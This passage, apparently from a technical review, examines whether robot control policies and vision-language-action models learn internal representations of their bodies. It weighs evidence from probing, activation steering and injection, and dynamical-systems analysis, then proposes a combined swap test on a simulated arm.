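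To look for a stable part, the team fed the same recorded observations to every policy and saved the activations of its hidden units. They linked two units if the cosine similarity of their activations was at least 0.7, ignoring its sign. Units joined by a chain of links formed a co-activation group. The team called the largest group in each layer the "self" and pooled all the other active units as "task" units.

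Comparing policies before and after a change of task takes an extra step, because a role that one unit plays in the old policy may belong to a different unit in the new one. An algorithm therefore paired the units one to one so that their activations matched as closely as possible overall. Each pair then received a persistence score,

$$p_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(a_k, a'_k) + \cos(r_k, r'_k)\right].$$

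Here $a_k$ lists the unit's activations over the shared observations, $r_k$ lists its similarities to the other units, and primes mark the values after the task changes. A unit scores close to 1 if it still responds in the same way and is still similar to the same units.

Across 916 task changes, the quadruped's self group changed an average of 16.9 percentage points less than its task units. The group contained about 80 of the 150 units in the first layer and about 30 in the second. In the walking-only runs, the largest group stayed small, and its score was almost the same as the other units' in the first layer and only modestly higher in the second. The six-legged robot and the arm showed the same kind of separation as the main quadruped runs, though with similarity thresholds of 0.55 and 0.9. On the quadruped, the gap held across a broad range of thresholds but collapsed at 0.95.

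The team then intervened while policies were learning a new behaviour. In the freezing test, they stopped training from changing the incoming weights of selected units, so those units kept what they had learned, but their activations could still vary. In the lesion test, they replaced the weights of up to 40 units per layer with random ones of similar overall size. Each comparison applied the same treatment to equal numbers of self and task units.

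| Intervention | Matched pairs | Better performance | Median advantage | Bootstrap support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 594 | With the self frozen | 1.6% | 92.7% |
| Lesion | 504 | With task units lesioned | 0.6% | 91.3% |

The team bootstrapped their results by drawing many random resamples, and the policies with a frozen self came out ahead in 92.7 per cent of those for freezing. This figure describes confidence in the direction of the difference, not its size. A second analysis, which ranked results within each type of task change so that differences in reward scale mattered less, gave more than 99 per cent support for both interventions. The differences are therefore probably real, but small.

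### Is the stable group about the body?

The freezing result follows partly from how the team chose the group. If some units hardly change when the task changes, preventing them from changing should do little harm. The lesion result is less predictable, but it shows only that the group matters slightly more than an equal number of other units. Damaging any features that all three behaviours use would have the same effect.

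The persistence score may also favour large groups. When 80 units respond in similar ways, the pairing algorithm can easily find a good match for each in the next policy. A unit with an unusual response has fewer candidates. This could produce part of the 16.9-point gap, and would also help explain why the gap nearly vanished in the walking-only runs, where the largest groups were small. Pairing units within artificial groups of different sizes would show how large the effect is.

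More importantly, the team never decoded a body parameter from the self group or changed a robot's body. The body was constant during training, but so were the sensor inputs, the flat ground, friction and gravity. The behaviours also had a lot in common. The rewards for wiggling and bobbing both penalised sideways drift and jerky movement, and the reward for walking penalised large or rapidly changing joint torques. Units that kept movements smooth could remain stable across all three behaviours without representing the legs' lengths or masses.

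Another reason the arm is a weak example of body knowledge is that its policy needs little information about the arm's geometry. The policy outputs four numbers, which in the Meta-World benchmark are a displacement of the hand and a gripper command, and the simulator turns these into movements of the arm.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have found only a generic shared backbone. They say a minimal self must remain stable as behaviour changes and must help the same body to act across those behaviours, and that a generic backbone would meet only the first condition. This reply isn't convincing, because a backbone of shared movement features would also help the body to walk, wiggle and bob, and damaging it would impair all three.

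Reversing the experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. The robot could keep walking while the experimenters changed its leg lengths from one phase to the next. The group should then be among the parts that change most if it encodes the body, but stay fairly stable if it encodes features of walking. Whichever explanation is right, the existing results show that training on a sequence of tasks can produce a stable core that nobody built in.

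### Steering speed and height

Steering can target something more specific than a large group of units. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, exploit the fact that VLAs begin as models trained on language. In each layer, one component called the feedforward network adds up fixed vectors,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

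where $x$ is the layer's input, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the vector that this neuron contributes. The language model's own output step can convert each $w_i$ into scores for words. If the highest-scoring words for a neuron are about speed, the neuron is a candidate for controlling speed. The researchers collected 10 or 20 such neurons and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot worked.

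They tried this on OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, in ten long simulated tasks. On average, the hand moved about 28 per cent further with the "fast" neurons raised than with the "slow" ones raised. Neurons associated with "up" had an average effect of 0.086 in the late layers and 0.007 in the early ones. Training on robot actions had therefore left some links between words and movement intact, even though the model no longer outputs words.

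Häon and colleagues also report steering a real UR5 arm. They fine-tuned another VLA, π0-FAST, on demonstrations in which the arm carried a toy penguin at various heights or a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The experiment compared the effect of steering to the effects of adding a word such as "low" to the instruction and of raising the activations of randomly chosen neurons. The random neurons are an important control because pushing almost any set of activations hard enough will change how a robot moves.

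Speed and height are properties of a movement, and a network could slow the arm by making its commands smaller, without any information about how long or heavy the arm is. The method also doesn't predict how much faster the arm should go when someone sets the "fast" neurons to 10. An internal estimate of load would allow a more exact test, since shifting that estimate by 1 kg should change the arm's upward force by the amount needed to hold 1 kg.

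Holding neurons at a constant value can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. The network's response may then reveal little about what those neurons do at their usual levels. Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk, but the mix of copied and existing activations can still be unnatural if the agent was doing something else in that run.

### Activations from another task

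Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made replacements of this kind in five VLAs. They worked mainly with π0.5, in which a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and an 18-layer network called the action expert turns the results into the next 50 movements. They recorded the action expert's activations during a successful attempt at one task, the source. They then gave the robot a different scene and task and, at every time step, overwrote the activations in two of the expert's layers with the recorded ones.

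In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the robot moved more like the source run than like a normal attempt at the new task. It completed the new task in only 2.6 per cent.

| Model | Episodes | Followed the source, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
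| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The main figures leave out near-ties, the steps at which the movement resembled both tasks about equally, and these made up 60 per cent of all steps on X-VLA. The last column includes them, but for X-VLA and GR00T it also uses fewer episodes (2,907 and 180) and compares hand velocity instead of commands. Measured the same way as π0.5, X-VLA scores 39.5 per cent.

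Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low figure to its design, which lets the action network take input from the vision-language model between its own processing steps. But the intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA because, for technical reasons, the team replaced only part of what each layer passes on, not all of it as in the other models.

The override depended on the content of the recorded activations, not just on how unusual they were. In the first of the two layers, the injected activations were on average 46.9 from the centre of the normal range, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations, on a measure that accounts for the normal spread of activations. But when the team injected random activations of the same size, which were at least as unusual, the resulting movements resembled the source only about as often as expected by chance.

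### Replaying the commands

The bigger problem is that the team used the recording to replace the outputs of the last two of the expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0). The replacement covered all 50 movement positions, so it erased whatever the expert had computed about the new scene and left only the final conversion into movements.

The experiment therefore came close to replaying the source run's motor commands. An exact replay would also ignore the new scene, fail at the new task and send the hand to where the old object used to be. In simulation, the commands weren't exact copies, because π0.5 builds its actions from random noise and the team didn't reuse the source run's noise.

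In one follow-up, the team mixed recorded and live activations. With one quarter recorded, 4 of 35 episodes followed the source, and with one half, 34 did. Simply averaging two sets of commands could produce much the same jump, because the team applied the mixture at both layers, so at the half-and-half setting only about a quarter of the live signal would remain after the second. The jump therefore may not mean that the network switched from one plan to another.

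In another control, the team shuffled the order of the recorded steps, and 87 per cent of 54 episodes still counted as following the source, compared with 100 per cent in the original order. The measure is lenient, so a high score doesn't mean that the robot carried out the source task from start to finish. The team also compared the overall shape of the hand's path in 338 episodes, and 87 per cent were closer to the source.

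The team repeated the experiment on a UR10e, a real industrial arm. They told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected activations from a block-stacking task, and it went for the blocks in all 26 attempts. When the tasks were swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm did the wrong task in none of 49 attempts without injection and in one of 48 with random activations.

They then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations injected, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 attempts, closing on air or on another block. Without the injection, the same policy went to the object's new position. So the policy could use its cameras to find an object that had moved, at least over this distance, and the injection prevented this. Replayed commands would explain both results.

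Grant and colleagues conclude that these VLAs learn motor programs tied to absolute coordinates in the workspace. They acknowledge that the coordinates might instead be relative to the scene, and that they didn't test this by shifting the whole simulated world. Evidence from uninjected policies is more persuasive. Grant and colleagues cite tests by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' pen-holder policy failed in a similar way when it kept reaching for the height of the old table.

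### What a path in space reveals about the arm

Even if a policy stores a path in workspace coordinates, the path describes where the hand should go, not how long the forearm is or how far each joint must turn. π0.5 outputs displacements and rotations of the hand along with a gripper command, so lower-level software can supply the arm's geometry. The same path could work on an arm with longer links if its software had the right lengths and the hand could reach along the whole path.

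To follow the path, the policy may need its hand's position, which is part of posture, but it could get that from a camera or a joint sensor at each step. It could therefore produce coordinate-bound movement without containing an estimate of any body parameter. All of these injections were also made between tasks on the same arm, so they couldn't have revealed such an estimate.

A smaller edit in the same study is closer to a proper interchange. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, which left the policy without a goal in a scene with several possible goals. They then added a single direction to the activations at the instruction's position in layer 2 of the vision-language model. They computed this direction from the average difference between activations under the real instruction and under the filler.

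With the edit, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 without the edit and 139 with the real instruction. Adding a random direction of the same size led to 6 successes, and adding a direction from another task led to 2. The edit was far from the output, so the network still had to find the object and work out the movements. This is good evidence that π0.5 uses the direction to represent which task to do. An experimenter could similarly compute a direction for forearm length from runs with long and short forearms, then test whether adding it shifts the hand by the predicted distance.

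### Information that is present but little used

Probing and intervention can give different results on the same activations. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured this difference for past camera images. They mainly studied Octo-Small, a policy with 27 million parameters that receives the current and previous images.

A linear probe could predict features of the previous image from the activations at that image's positions in the network, with an $R^2$ that peaked at 0.40 in layer 4. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so Liao and Cao subtracted what a probe could already predict using the current image and trained new probes on the remainder. The best of 81 versions scored 0.019, so almost everything the first probe found about the previous image was also available from the current one.

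The intervention replaced the activations for the previous image with those from another episode, and the effect was measured by how much the action changed. Octo's actions vary randomly, so even replacing activations with identical copies appears to change the action, by about 0.15 on the study's scale. This amount was subtracted from every result. A study of stored body parameters would need the same correction, because such noise could easily hide a small predicted error.

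They then made the current image black to see whether the policy would rely more on the previous one. The effect of the swap rose by 0.054 in layer 4 but didn't rise measurably in layer 6, although the probe could still read the previous image there. Blocking the network's access to those activations, instead of replacing them, also had a much smaller effect from layer 6 onwards, though not quite zero. By that depth, the network may already have copied what it needs to the part that produces the action, so the information left behind would be readable but mostly irrelevant. Whether a state counts as used can therefore depend on where in the network the experimenter tests it.

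Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the past only when the present image is almost completely lost. That seems too strong, because the swap still had an effect of 0.356 at the first layer and 0.271 at layer 2 when the current image was intact. Blackening the image only increased Octo's reliance on the past. Some of the effect with the image intact may come from pairing one episode's present with another's past, which is again an unnatural combination.

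CronusVLA, which has a different design, behaved differently. Its reliance on the past fell from 0.050 to 0.036 when the current image went black. Injecting the past from another episode also pushed its actions towards that episode's actions. In Octo, by contrast, restoring the robot's own earlier image didn't repair the actions that the black image had disrupted. Two policies can evidently contain equally little separate information about the past and still use it differently.

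The audit used 250 pairs of recorded images, and no policy moved a robot, so it doesn't show how these differences affect performance. It also examined images rather than the body. Its results still matter for learned body parameters, because a policy can often infer a load or a limb's length only by comparing several moments of movement. Octo receives two images, and the older one adds almost nothing that a linear probe can find. If Octo has any information about the arm's length or weight, it probably comes from the arm's appearance in the current image or from what Octo learned in training.

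## Describing policies as dynamical systems

Probing and intervention both start with a guess about what an internal state represents. A researcher can instead study how a policy's activations and the robot's body change together over time. This approach appeals to supporters of nonrepresentational accounts because it can explain behaviour without assigning a meaning to any internal state. But such an explanation may not rule out a body representation.

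### Fixed points, attractors and limit cycles

A dynamical system has a set of possible states, called its state space, and a rule that turns each state into the next. A state has to include everything needed to predict what follows. For the motor controller that keeps a running sum of its errors, two numbers are enough under a constant load $d$: the joint's position $x$ and the sum $z$. Substituting the controller's command into the joint's equation gives

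$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - 0.1z_t + d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + x_t.$$

Each state is a point on a plane, and the point traces a path as the controller runs. With a load of 0.1, the point $x=0$, $z=1$ stays where it is, so it is a fixed point. Paths that start elsewhere approach it, so it is also an attractor. Other fixed points repel nearby paths, and saddle points attract them along some directions and repel them along others.

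An attractor can also be a loop, called a limit cycle. In steady walking, the legs repeat the same pattern and return to it after a small stumble. A frictionless pendulum repeats its motion too, but it has no limit cycle, because a push makes it swing wider permanently.

To find out what happens near a fixed point, researchers linearise the rule. They replace it with a matrix that multiplies any small deviation at each step:

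$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x_{t+1}\\ \Delta z_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x_t\\ \Delta z_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix give the factors by which deviations grow or shrink. If they all have magnitudes below 1, the fixed point is an attractor. Here both have a magnitude of about 0.77, so a deviation shrinks by an average of about 23 per cent per step. They are also complex numbers, so the joint overshoots and swings back as it settles.

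A recurrent network has too many variables for anyone to find its fixed points by hand, so researchers use an optimiser. They hold the input $o$ constant, start from many random hidden states $h$, and adjust each one to minimise $\lVert f(h,o)-h\rVert^2$ until the network's update $f$ barely changes it. They then linearise the network at each point they find.

The finite-time Lyapunov measure also works away from fixed points. The researcher runs the system twice, making a tiny change to the state in the second run, and records the distance $\delta$ between the two runs over $K$ steps:

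$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\log\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}} = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}.$$

$\lambda$ is the average change per step in the natural log of the gap between the runs. It is negative when the runs converge, positive when they move apart, and close to zero when the gap stays about the same. If the gap shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0001 in ten steps, $\lambda$ is −0.23. For the controller with the running sum, $\lambda$ approaches −0.26 over a long run.

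Analysing the controller without the joint would be misleading. If the position reading is stuck at 0, the sum never changes, so every value of $z$ is a fixed point. If the reading is stuck at 0.1, $z$ keeps growing, so there is no fixed point. The single attractor at $z=1$ exists only when the controller and the joint are connected, and its location depends on the load. The state space therefore has to include the controller, the body, and any part of the surroundings that affects them.

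### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Randall Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a complete simulated agent as a dynamical system. The agent moves left and right as an object falls towards it, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors that cover an angle of 30 degrees, and a network of 14 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the network's connections by repeatedly varying them and keeping the versions that performed best. The best agent scored 97 per cent on average over 10,000 random trials.

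This agent first centres itself under the object, then moves back and forth beneath it. These movements shrink until the agent is directly under a circle, but end in a large movement away from a diamond. Tests with other shapes showed that the agent responds mainly to an object's width. Circles are 30 units wide and diamonds about 42, and the agent switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units.

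The joint system has 16 state variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's position relative to the agent. It has no fixed points because the object never stops falling, so Beer worked out what the network would do if the object froze in place. The sensor inputs would then be constant, and the network would settle at a fixed point that sets the agent's horizontal velocity. A map of these velocities for every object position has regions where the agent would move towards the object, regions where it would move away, and a central region where it would come to rest.

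During a real trial, the object and agent keep moving, so the network lags behind the velocities on the map. The agent overshoots the centre and turns back, which produces the scanning. The network can't oscillate when its input is constant, so the scanning comes from the loop of network, movement and sensing. The agent catches a circle if the network settles while the object is still in the resting region. With a diamond, the regions that push the agent away are larger, so it moves aside before it can come to rest.

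The agent wrongly caught some objects about 40 units wide. Beer analysed how its paths shifted with object width and predicted two more ranges of width in which it would catch objects wider than the diamond. He found them at about 48 to 54 units and from about 59 units upwards. He also predicted that briefly cutting one connection at the right moment would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

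This explanation involves no representation of width. Beer found no evidence that any combination of neurons represented it, and he found no clear moment of decision. When he swapped a circle for a diamond during the fall, the outcome depended on exactly when he made the swap, until very late in the trial. Virgo and colleagues cite the agent as one that apparently works without a model, although their theorem lets an observer attribute one to it.

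The dynamical explanation is more certain than the claim that the agent doesn't represent width. Beer examined when each neuron was active, but he didn't train a probe to predict width from their combined activity. The object is also always in view, so the agent has little need to represent it internally, as he acknowledges. The size of the agent's own body never changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent represents body parameters.

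In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the study, Clark also worries that a description that treats neurons, limbs and surroundings as interchangeable variables could miss the state that carries a correct judgement. A child playing the same game, for example, might know at once that she had moved the wrong way and still be unable to correct the movement. The simulated agent has no such gap between judgement and movement, because its movements are the only evidence of its judgements. A robot could have one if, for example, it correctly estimated a load that its motors were too weak to lift.

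*Information and Dynamics in Brain Body Environment Systems*, the abstract of a talk by Beer from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, describes his later work with Paul Williams on a task that requires memory. Two objects fall in turn, and the agent must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. An information-theoretic analysis traced how information about the objects' sizes moved through the system and combined into a decision. A dynamical analysis described the geometry and timing of the same process. Both accounts explain the same agent, and the success of one is not evidence against the other.

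Both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolved. A hypothetical agent could store the first object's size as a level of neural activity. Another could move to a position that depends on the size and later use that position instead of a memory. A probe trained only on the second agent's neurons might miss where the information was stored.

### Fixed points in a walking controller

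The same tools work on much larger networks. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) studies recurrent controllers for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each controller receives 36 signals, including the body's speed, its tilt and the joint angles, and sends torques to 12 motors. Its recurrent state has 256 numbers.

The team compared two recurrent controllers that differed in how training had shaped their memory. Training a recurrent network involves tracing errors back through a limited number of time steps, which was 16 (0.32 seconds) for one controller and 4 (0.08 seconds) for the other. The team also trained a feedforward controller, which has no memory.

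During training, some versions received random pushes of up to 0.23 times the robot's weight along each axis. With this training, the 16-step controller reliably recovered from sideways pushes of 3 to 3.5 times the robot's weight, depending on the direction, and the 4-step controller recovered from pushes of 1.5 to 2.5 times the robot's weight. The feedforward controller did better than the 4-step one, and it did better than both when training included no pushes. A robot can therefore recover from a hard push without any stored estimate, at least when its sensors report the body's speed directly.

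Rush and colleagues then searched for fixed points in the recurrent networks with no sensory input. The 16-step network had three: two attractors and a saddle point between them. The 4-step network had seven: two attractors, four saddle points and one point on the border of stability. When commanded to stand still with all sensor readings at zero, the 4-step controller stepped in place, while the 16-step controller balanced without stepping. The team connects the stepping to the 4-step network's more complicated set of fixed points.

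That connection is plausible, but the comparison involves only one trained network of each kind. The layers before the recurrent network also add constant terms, so its input isn't exactly zero even when all sensor readings are zero. A network without sensory input can also behave differently from one connected to its body, like the load controller with a stuck reading.

The team also altered the recurrent state during walking, pushing it along the directions in which it varied most. Pushes in the direction the state was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, while pushes at right angles to that direction hardly changed it. The activity returned to its normal pattern in less than half a gait cycle. This is as expected of a limit cycle, where a displacement away from the loop dies out and a displacement along it puts the robot earlier or later in its stride. The interventions are therefore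 evidence that the state tracks the stage of the stride, which is closer to posture than to a body parameter.

In another test, Rush and colleagues set the recurrent state to zero. The less robust robots kept walking, which the team interprets as a sign that these robots' controllers rely more on sensory input. Guan and colleagues' fly-inspired controller failed under repeated resets, but the resets also disrupted its motor commands directly.

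A physical push accelerates the robot's body, but the controller doesn't receive acceleration as an input. The team suggests that the recurrent state may encode it. They add that the 16-step controller may do this better because its training window is longer than a 0.1-second push, while the 4-step controller's is shorter. They acknowledge that this explanation needs support from decoding analysis, so the dynamical study still needs a probe. Even a successful probe would provide information about movement, not about limb length or mass, and the team doesn't report varying either of those in training.

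### Loops in mazes and video games

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for limit cycles in a wider range of networks. They trained three recurrent architectures (a basic recurrent network, a GRU, and the newer Mamba) with both ordinary reinforcement learning and an evolutionary method. The tasks were small grid mazes and Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels.

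In each trial, the agent faced the same maze or level several times, returning to the start after each episode but keeping its hidden state. Once it had settled on a route, the hidden state traced a closed loop, and usually returned to that loop after a disturbance. The Lyapunov measure, calculated over 1,000 steps for three combinations of task, architecture and training method, was consistently negative for trained policies and positive for random networks.

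The episode resets partly explain these loops. An agent that repeats its route receives the same sequence of observations in every episode. Suppose each step shrinks the gap between any two hidden states to at most a fraction $c < 1$ of its previous size. After an episode of $T$ steps, at most $c^T$ of the gap remains, which is about half a per cent for $c = 0.9$ and $T = 50$. The hidden states at the start of successive episodes therefore converge on one value, and the hidden state settles into the same sequence in every episode. Li and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, but argue that resets are not the whole explanation.

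In support, they replayed a recorded sequence of observations to 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the loops that formed produced the wrong actions, and an agent taking those actions would not have received the recorded observations. A working loop therefore requires the policy's actions and the environment's responses to be consistent with each other. But the resets made the replayed sequence periodic, so the test doesn't show that the loops would form without resets.

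This matters for robots because a simulator returns the maze agent to its starting point, whereas a walking robot has to bring its own legs back to the start of each stride. Recovery was also slower in two games with moving enemies or prey, where the agent's observations repeat less. Li and colleagues did not test continuous control, which robot joints require, so their results don't show how a policy controls a physical body. They suggest that policies for continuous control might settle at fixed points or behave chaotically.

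These experiments show that a policy's hidden state can lie on a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states, and carry information that the policy uses. The loops for similar routes lay close together. Distances between loops correlated with differences between routes at 0.95 in one maze experiment, and at 0.85 and 0.75 in two experiments on the game Jumper.

To test whether the agent used this information, Li and colleagues injected a hidden state from a loop that had already settled on the best route. With the injected state, the agent settled after about 50 steps of exploration instead of the usual 250 or so. This advantage remained when they kept only the directions most closely related to the route, and disappeared when they randomised those directions. The hidden state therefore carried information about parts of the maze that the agent couldn't see.

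### Can a dynamical system also contain a representation?

A successful dynamical explanation of a system doesn't show that the system has no representations, though some dynamicists have inferred this. The load controller illustrates why. For every load $d$ it has one attractor, at $x=0$ and $z=10d$, and as the load varies continuously these attractors form a line. We can predict everything the controller does from its two equations, without referring to representation. But with the motor unchanged, $z$ also tracks the load, and swapping its value causes a predictable error.

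A walking policy could treat limb length in the same way. Suppose its hidden state settles into a slightly different cycle for every leg length from 25 to 30 cm, and the policy uses the difference to place each foot. The cycles would form a continuous set of attractors, and the hidden state's position within that set would be an estimate of leg length. Beer accepts the term "representation" where researchers can reliably identify internal states that stand for an agent's goals or surroundings. He doubts only that they will find many such states.

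Dynamical analysis can even help find such states. For instance, the load controller's memory shows up as the line of fixed points when its position reading is stuck at 0. A policy with a similar line of fixed points under constant input could store a body parameter without fresh evidence. But finding the line wouldn't be enough to establish that it does, because the policy might use the line to store something else, such as its route or its stage in a task.

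Stability alone doesn't distinguish the two accounts. The controller without the running sum, which follows the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + d$, also has one attractor for each load, at $x=2d$. Its Lyapunov measure is −0.69, which is more negative than the −0.26 of the controller with the sum. Changing the load moves the attractor to a different joint position in the controller without the sum, but changes only the attractor's internal value $z$ in the controller with it. A set of attractors is therefore evidence of a body representation only if the internal states differ between bodies by more than the current sensor readings can explain.

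### A result that would favour the nonrepresentational account

A dynamical study could support the nonrepresentational account if a model of the coupled system predicted the robot's behaviour on bodies not used to build the model, and if no internal variable both tracked the body and, when swapped between robots, made each move as though it had the other's body. Suppose such a model predicts the stride length of a robot with 25 cm legs and one with 30 cm legs, and the largest push from which each can recover. Suppose also that the policy's internal state is the same for both robots whenever their recent sensor readings match. Copying the state from one robot to the other may shift the timing of a stride, but it doesn't make the foot land as though the leg were 5 cm longer or shorter.

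Accurately predicting an agent's behavior from a dynamical description doesn't show that the agent lacks a body model, because a robot with an explicit body model is a dynamical system too. Someone with the iCub's software and a good simulation of its body could predict its movements from the coupled system, even though the software contains the length of every link. The argument against a body model therefore depends largely on looking for a suitable internal variable and not finding one. Beer, Rush and colleagues, and Li and colleagues didn't run this search on agents with different bodies, so their studies can't establish that such a variable is absent.

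A failed search for a body estimate is convincing only if the same methods succeed on a policy known to contain one. The walking policy of Kumar and colleagues would be a useful check because it receives a code that reflects the robot's load. Their adaptation module keeps recalculating this code, so a code copied in from a robot with a heavier load would last only until the next recalculation. An experimenter who saw its effect fade might wrongly conclude that the policy didn't use the code. Instead, the experimenter could hold the copied code in place for several strides and check whether the legs push too hard by the predicted amount.

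## A combined test for a learned body representation

Probes, interventions and dynamical analysis each leave open explanations that one of the others could rule out. The combined test is a proposal that uses methods researchers have already applied separately, mostly to language models.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) applies some of these steps together to a world model for simulated walking and hopping robots. The team split the model's 32-number state into four groups, checked that each group was active, probed it, then replaced it with its average value to see what changed. But replacing a group with its average is a lesion, not a swap, and the probes measured changes in posture, such as torso angle, rather than body parameters.

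### Two controllers and one arm

Suppose a horizontal arm of length $L$ turns about a fixed shoulder. With the joint at angle $A$, the hand's distance from a baseline is

$$y = L\sin A.$$

The task is to bring the hand to a target line 0.5 m from the baseline.

Controller M stores an estimate of the arm's length, $\hat L$, and computes the angle it needs as $A = \arcsin(T/\hat L)$, where $T$ is the target's distance. Controller F, which stores nothing, uses a camera to compare the hand with the target and at each step turns the joint 4° for every 10 cm of remaining error.

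On a 1.0 m arm, M and F both end at 30°. If someone fits a 1.2 m arm and M's length estimate stays at 1.0 m, M still turns to 30° and the hand goes to 0.6 m instead of 0.5 m. If the estimate is corrected to 1.2 m, M turns to 24.6° and succeeds. M could make this correction itself by dividing the hand's observed distance by the sine of the joint angle, since 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. F also ends at 24.6°, without any estimate of arm length.

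After the reach, the target and the joint angle determine the arm's length, because $T/\sin A$ is 1.2 for both controllers. If F were a network that also received the joint angle, a flexible probe could therefore read the length from its activations, even for arms that weren't used to train the probe. A better time to probe is before the reach, with the arm at 0°. The hand is then on the baseline whatever the arm's length, so F's inputs contain no information about the length, while M already has its estimate.

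Swapping the arm-length estimate separates the controllers more clearly, because F has no such variable. If an experimenter copies M's estimate of 1.2 m into a run with a 1.0 m arm, M turns to 24.6° and the hand stops at 0.417 m, one sixth short of the target. The hand also stops one sixth short at any other target $T$, because it reaches only $TL/\hat L$.

The experimenter can also interfere with the camera. Suppose the 1.2 m arm has reached 0.5 m, M's estimate is correct, and the camera's reading of the hand freezes at that value. If the target moves to 0.6 m, M turns to 30° and succeeds. F keeps receiving an error of 10 cm, so it turns 4° at every step, passes 30° on the second step and keeps turning.

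Delaying the camera is a less decisive test. If the images are two steps old, F swings back and forth around the target and never settles. But if F turned only 2° for every 10 cm of error, it would settle despite the delay. Coping with a delay is therefore not evidence of a stored length.

### A stored angle can pass for a stored length

A third controller, R, stores the angle that last worked for each target. After practice on the 1.2 m arm, the angle it stores for the 0.5 m target is 24.6°. Copying that angle into a run with a 1.0 m arm makes the hand stop at 0.417 m, the same point as with M, although R has no estimate of arm length.

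Testing another target distinguishes M from R. With the swapped estimate, M also misses a target at 0.3 m, stopping at 0.25 m. R uses a separate entry for 0.3 m, so it reaches that target if it has practised the reach on the 1.0 m arm.

A different kind of action, such as pushing, is an even better test. Pushing with a given force at right angles to the arm requires a joint torque equal to the force times the arm's length. If M estimates the length of a 1.0 m arm as 1.2 m and the task calls for 10 N, M applies 12 N·m and pushes with 12 N. Changing R's entries for reaching has no effect on how hard R pushes.

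R is a simple case of a distributed action-specific code, which spreads information about length over many stored responses that each serve one action. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a machine translation system, which could have been using gender directly or using profession as a proxy. Both interpretations were reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs could show which was right.

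### Training the networks

An experimenter could scale the example up by training recurrent networks to control the arm in simulation. Each network would receive the joint angle, the camera's measurement of the hand, a force reading from the hand, and the target or required push. It would output the joint's torque directly, so no other software would need the arm's length.

The arm's length would vary between 0.8 and 1.2 m during training, with lengths from 0.95 to 1.05 m held out for testing. Its mass would vary independently, so that a sluggish arm wasn't always a long one. Each episode would begin with a few practice reaches. The simulator would then lock the joint at 0° for two seconds before a final reach or push.

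The main group of networks would always have working sensors and earn more reward for finishing quickly. They could correct every movement through feedback, so storing the length would be useful but not essential. A second group would often lose the camera and force readings after the practice reaches, which would make storing the length essential. If only the second group stored it, that would mean such networks can learn to store the length but don't when feedback is available.

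Two more groups would test the method itself. One would receive the true length as an input. The other would have no memory and receive only the remaining errors in position and force, so it couldn't store the length.

Each group should contain about ten networks, trained from different random starting weights. Each network should count as one result, because even thousands of episodes from a single network can't show whether another training run would produce the same solution.

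### Finding and swapping the estimate

The experimenter would first probe the hidden state at the end of the pause, using the usual controls for copied inputs, untrained networks and unfamiliar bodies. They would then look for a variable to swap.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a "what-then-where" approach, in which researchers choose a candidate algorithm and then search the network for states that act as its variables. Here the algorithm is M and the variable is $\hat L$. Distributed alignment search, a common method for this, learns a transformation of the hidden state that puts the variable in a few of the new coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the transformation is trained on swaps while the network's weights stay frozen, and is scored by how often new swaps produce the predicted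 behaviour.

The prediction comes from M. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for the output that the candidate algorithm would give after the swap. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes how to generate such predictions by freezing the environment, changing the algorithm's variable and letting the algorithm continue. For the arm, the experimenter would pause the simulation with a 1.0 m arm at 0°, set M's estimate to 1.2, and record that the hand stops at 0.417 m.

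A network probably won't match this exactly, so the score should be continuous:

$$E = \frac{y_{\text{swap}} - y_{\text{normal}}}{TL/L_{\text{donor}} - T}.$$

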